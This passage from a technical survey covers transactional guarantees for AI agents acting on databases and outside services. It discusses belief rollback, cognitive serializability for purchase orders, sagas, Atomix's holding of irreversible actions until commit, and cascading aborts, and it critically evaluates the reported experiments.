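Replay also restores an agent's mistakes. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a cloud system and wrongly concludes, after a network fault, that Database-3 has crashed. The agent shuts the database down. If an operator restores the database but leaves the agent's context unchanged, the agent still believes the database has crashed and shuts it down again.

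He and Yu propose epistemic state replication, which keeps two kinds of record for each agent. The evidence log contains observations and is identical on every replica, as in an ordinary replicated state machine. The belief record contains the agent's conclusions, each linked to the evidence and earlier beliefs that support it, and may differ between replicas. To roll back a false belief, the system removes it and everything derived from it. If a removed belief also had independent support, a model tries to derive it again from what remains.

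Replicas may hold different beliefs as long as the distance between them, on some measure of meaning, is at most ε. He and Yu's definition of semantic linearizability allows the same tolerance. It requires operations to follow a single real-time order and each read to return a meaning within ε of the latest write. The strength of this guarantee depends on the measure, which might be a fixed policy check, a classifier or a comparison of embeddings. Small differences can also add up. If A is within ε of B and B is within ε of C, A and C may be up to 2ε apart.

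He and Yu also prove a bound on how far two replicas drift apart. Suppose each shared update shrinks the distance between them to a fraction γ of what it was, and errors then add δ on average. The expected distance eventually settles at no more than

δ ÷ (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. This limit depends on the assumption that updates bring the replicas closer together. He and Yu acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that language models don't generally satisfy it without fixed rules for resolving contradictions.

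The evidence from He and Yu is one recorded simulation with five agents (two on Gemini 1.5 Pro, two on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on Llama 3 70B). After a false alarm, agents made an average of 6.4 further mistakes when only the physical system was restored, and 0.15 when the false belief was also removed. He and Yu call these results illustrative because they kept no repeated trials and didn't save the exact prompts or model settings.

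In the same simulation, sharing only conclusions allowed 12.4 transactions per second, compared with 2.6 when the replicas copied each other's full reasoning. Replicas can stay identical with even less work if one agent makes each decision and the others copy it from the log without its reasoning, just as a database reapplies "x becomes 220". The case for replicating beliefs is strongest when the replicas must keep reasoning for themselves.

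## A purchase order: facts outside the database and actions that cannot be undone

A database can put only its own reads and writes in order, but agents also act on facts stored elsewhere. The main example in *When AI Agents Commit*, by He and Yu, is an agent that buys supplies for a company. The agent reads the stock level from a database. It also reads the vendor's accreditation certificate, the company's spending policy and a manager's approval. After several seconds of reasoning, it submits a purchase order.

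Suppose the certifier revokes the vendor's certificate during those seconds. The database receives the order, finds no conflict with any other transaction and commits it. The database's history is serializable, because the certificate isn't an item in the database. But the company has ordered from a vendor that is no longer accredited.

Adding the certificate to the history wouldn't solve the problem, because the history would still be serializable, as it was with Khan's flight booking for the wrong date. In the equivalent serial order, the company orders first and the certifier revokes the certificate afterwards.

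### Cognitive serializability

He and Yu's stricter standard, cognitive serializability, rules out this order. The committed changes must be equivalent to a serial run, and for each change there must be a moment when every fact shown to the agent still has the value the agent saw. Suppose the software secures outside fact j at time a(j), and the change becomes durable (able to survive a crash) at time d. The common moment s must satisfy

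a(j) ≤ s ≤ d for every outside fact j,

and each fact must stay the same from a(j) until d. He and Yu call this standard "strict", but it doesn't imply strict serializability, because it doesn't force unrelated transactions into real-time order.

If all the facts were in one database, this would amount to the check that optimistic concurrency control makes at commit. Outside facts are harder to protect because the certifier can revoke the certificate between the check and the commit.

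In the protocol's first step, capture, trusted software delivers every input to the agent, including anything the agent retrieves from stored memory, and records each input's value and source. It records every input because nobody can tell which ones influenced the model. For the certificate, it records both the contents of the file and the fact that the certifier currently lists that file as valid, because revoking a certificate doesn't change its contents.

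The agent then proposes an operation, such as an order for 60 units. Trusted software works out the exact database change and which facts need protection. It digitally signs this information and the captured values so that any later alteration is detectable. The agent can request extra checks but can't remove any.

At commit, the software locks the relevant database rows and asks the certifier for a grant, a signed promise that the certificate's status won't change until this order is durable. Once it has every lock and grant, the software compares the captured values with the current ones and writes the order only if they match. It holds the locks and grants until the order is durable, so the reasoning behind two-phase locking applies to the grants as well as to the database rows.

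The database stores a receipt in the same transaction as the order, so neither can exist without the other. Until the receipt arrives, the agent's record that it has placed the order remains tentative. The receipt also allows the certifier to end the grant. The certifier can't end it on a timeout, because the order might still commit. If nobody can establish whether the order committed, the certifier has to keep the grant in force indefinitely.

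### Checking the order against current facts

The weaker standard, effect-compatible admission, accepts an order based on outdated facts if a registered rule allows it under the current ones. The rule has to consider all the current facts together. Suppose a company has 20 units on order from a vendor, with a limit of 100, and the agent orders 50 more. If other orders raise the existing amount to 45, the total is 95, which is allowed. If the limit falls to 80 instead, the total is 70, which is also allowed. But if both change, the total of 95 exceeds the limit of 80, and checking each change separately would miss this.

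This standard establishes that the order is permitted, but not that the agent would still choose it. If another vendor has just halved its price, the order may comply with every rule and still be a poor purchase. However, fewer orders have to start again under this standard. In a simulation by He and Yu, outside documents or policies changed during 20% of transactions. Under the strict standard, 80.1% of transactions committed, compared with 92.8% under the weaker one.

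### What the 28 histories can show

He and Yu built a prototype on the PostgreSQL database and tested it on 28 histories, each with a deliberate fault, such as a withdrawn approval or an order altered after sealing. They ran each history 100 times. PostgreSQL's ordinary serializable mode accepted every order in the history where the manager's approval was no longer valid. He and Yu report that the prototype handled all 28 histories as specified and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit.

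One of these results contradicts the specification. In this history, the agent orders 60 units, the company already has 45 on order, and the limit has fallen to 80. The total is 105, so the weaker standard should reject the order, as He and Yu explain when they define that standard. But they report that the prototype accepted the order in all 100 runs, and they give 60 + 45 ≤ 80 as the reason. Either the program used different numbers or it accepted an invalid order, so this history can't count as a pass.

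Even a perfect score would show only that the program follows its designers' rules when it meets faults they anticipated. He and Yu describe the test as evidence of conformance, not proof. The test simulated reasoning delays, averaging 1.4 seconds, instead of running a language model. None of the systems they compared with the prototype looked up the outside facts again just before committing, so the test doesn't show how much protection the grants add beyond what that lookup alone would give.

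The performance figures also need careful interpretation. He and Yu report a peak of 1,842 transactions per second with 32 workers. If each worker handled one order at a time and reasoned for 1.4 seconds, together they would complete only about 23 per second, so the peak figure must leave out the reasoning time. The median and 99th-percentile overheads exactly equal the sums of the corresponding figures for the four stages of a commit, which is rarely true of measured totals. The mean overhead of 3.22 milliseconds doesn't have this problem, because the mean of a total is the sum of the stage means. But it was measured with the services that issued the grants on a fast local network. A certifier reached over the internet could take much longer to reply, and the database rows would stay locked until it did.

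### Sagas

Grants are meant to stop a bad order before it takes effect. A saga instead lets each step take effect and reverses it if a later step fails. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for long-running transactions, and *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted the idea to teams of agents.

A saga divides a task into steps T1 to Tn, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Every step Ti has a compensation Ci that reverses its effect. If step 4 fails, the system runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order. In Chang and Geng's example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there and a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

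Other agents can see the completed steps before the saga ends. Suppose a department has a budget of 100, and a purchasing saga reserves 60 of it. A second agent wants to spend 50, sees only 40 left and tells its supplier that the deal is off. The first purchase then fails, and its compensation restores the budget to 100. The second agent has turned down a purchase the department could afford, which wouldn't have happened if it had never seen the failed saga's reservation.

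The two tasks are therefore not serializable as whole transactions, although their individual steps may be. Chang and Geng require equivalence to a serial run, but they also write that SagaLLM relaxes isolation. Compensation alone can't provide that equivalence, because it doesn't change what other agents have already read or done.

Some actions can't be fully reversed. Cancelling a flight may involve a fee. A refund returns the money, but the supplier may already have shipped the goods. An email can't be unsent. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient may have acted on the original.

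Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems in March 2025, alongside Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one problem, friends had to collect passengers and run errands before a wedding, and at 1:00 p.m. an accident tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised schedule had Pat leave for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent using that schedule to compensate for earlier actions would have tried to reverse the wrong steps. SagaLLM guards against this by logging completed actions outside the model.

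The experiment doesn't measure how well compensation works. Chang and Geng report example schedules and a table of qualitative ratings but no success rates, and the agents made no real bookings that could fail. o1's schedule also got everyone to the wedding on time, though less efficiently than possible, even though Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly.

### Holding actions until commit

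*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with delay. Its software sits between agents and tools, and handles each call according to whether its effect can be reversed. It carries out reversible actions, such as refundable bookings, immediately and compensates for them if the transaction aborts. It delays local changes until commit if they can wait. It also holds irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, and the agent receives only a notice that the call is queued.

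Atomix seals a transaction when the agent has no more calls to make, then waits for earlier work on the same resources. It numbers operations in order as they arrive. Each resource r has a frontier, a counter that moves up to a number only when every transaction with a lower number that uses r has finished. A transaction T can commit when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed,

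where e(T) is the highest number given to any of T's operations. Suppose orders 5 and 7 both use the same vendor account, and order 7 includes a confirmation email. Atomix holds the email until order 5 has committed or aborted. If order 5 changed something that order 7 had read, Atomix aborts order 7 and tries it again, and the original email never goes out.

Reversible actions are still visible to outsiders before the transaction commits. If an agent reserves the last hotel room and cancels it a minute later, another guest may already have gone elsewhere. Atomix can stop its own transactions from committing on the basis of unfinished work, but it can't control what other customers do.

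To test the delay, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a workflow that included an email and made it abort in five ways, such as a tool failure or a timeout, 100 times each. A correct system would send none of these 500 emails:

| Method | Emails sent in error |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Sagas | 400 of 500 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |
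| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 of 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to send. Atomix's zero is expected, since it holds emails until commit. The 300 errors are more informative, because they show how much depends on a developer classifying each tool correctly. Try-confirm-cancel, in which a system makes a provisional request and later confirms or cancels it, did equally well but needed about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

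A second test measured recovery from faults. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, worked on retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, while 30% of tool calls failed or misbehaved. It completed 17 of 30 tasks without duplicates or leftover effects with Atomix and 16 with checkpoint replay, a statistical tie. It completed 7% with sagas and none without protection. When there were no faults, GPT-4.1 completed only 6 of 10 tasks, so Atomix came close to the model's fault-free result.

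Atomix's advantage over replay appeared in a scripted test, without a language model, that combined faults with conflicting agents and irreversible confirmations. At the same fault rate, 65% of runs were clean with Atomix and 25% with replay, which could resend a confirmation. Two older methods did about as well as Atomix on this measure, with 63% of runs clean under try-confirm-cancel and 62% under optimistic control. The argument for Atomix over these two methods is that try-confirm-cancel needs extra code and optimistic control rejects commits.

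Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or neither does. If it releases a payment and the confirmation email then keeps failing, the transaction is half finished, and Atomix can only record which part went through. To avoid this, the payment and email services would have to share a commit protocol.

### Work based on a withdrawn plan

Compensation becomes harder when other agents have built on the work to be reversed. Khan tested this with a supervisor that could withdraw a plan after other agents had started to rely on it. If their work remains, the system contains results based on the withdrawn plan.

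Khan's guarded system records what each piece of work depends on. When a supervisor withdraws a plan, the system also cancels the work that depends on it, directly or through other agents' work. This is called a cascading abort. Supervisors from three model families withdrew their plans in 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of sessions, or 120 sessions in total. Dependent work remained uncancelled in all 120 sessions without the guard and in none with it.

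The contrast follows from the design, because the unguarded system had no record of dependencies to act on. The withdrawal rates are more informative, because they indicate how much finished work the guard could discard. When an agent withdraws a plan, the system has to discard any tasks that other agents have finished based on it, however well they did them. The guard could therefore discard finished work in nearly half of all sessions with the model family that withdrew plans most often, but would discard none with the family that never withdrew a plan.

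Cancelling records isn't enough if the dependent work has left the system. If an agent has already sent an order to the vendor, the company has to ask the vendor to cancel it.

### Wait, stage, compensate or ask

Waiting is the safest choice when the irreversible action can come last. The agent can compare vendors, reserve the budget and prepare the order, and the software can send the order after every check has passed. Waiting doesn't work if the agent needs the result to continue, such as when it can't arrange delivery without the vendor's order number. As in CoAgent, one slow agent can also delay every agent behind it.

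Staging the order solves the first of these problems. The vendor reserves the stock and gives the agent an order number, but doesn't ship anything until the agent confirms. Like a lease on a lock, the reservation needs a time limit. Mraz and colleagues note that agents' transactions may last hours, so a short limit would also cancel legitimate orders.

If a vendor doesn't offer provisional orders, compensation may be the only way for an agent to get a real order number and still be able to change its plan. Compensation works much better for a hotel room with free cancellation than for a payment to a supplier who ships within minutes.

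A person can catch mistakes that none of these methods address, such as an order for the wrong product. But a person's approval can also become outdated. A manager who approves an order at 10:00 doesn't know that the certifier will revoke the certificate at 10:05. The approval should therefore cover one exact order, and the software should still check the other facts at commit. Mraz and colleagues see human checkpoints as a safeguard that is useful for now but too slow for urgent work.

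The main objection to the stronger guarantees is that few outside services offer the necessary guards. A certifier that has just discovered fraud has little reason to delay a revocation while a customer's software commits an order. Better software on the customer's side can't fully replace the certifier's cooperation. He and Yu prove that if the checking software can't distinguish a valid order from an invalid one, it can't accept the valid order without sometimes accepting the invalid one.

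Mraz and colleagues want outside services to accept writes that take effect only if certain facts are still true, and to declare which operations are reversible and how to reverse them. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, already lets developers attach similar labels to tools. But the labels have to be correct; the misconfigured version of Atomix, for example, sent 300 emails.

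A late check may be good enough for facts that rarely change. Suppose an agent reasons for ten minutes, and revocations occur at random times. Rechecking the certificate 50 milliseconds before the order commits shortens the period in which a revocation could be missed from 600 seconds to 0.05, which makes the error 12,000 times less likely. Holding a guard until commit matters more for facts that change often, such as stock levels and remaining budgets, and a company usually keeps those in its own database, where it can lock them.
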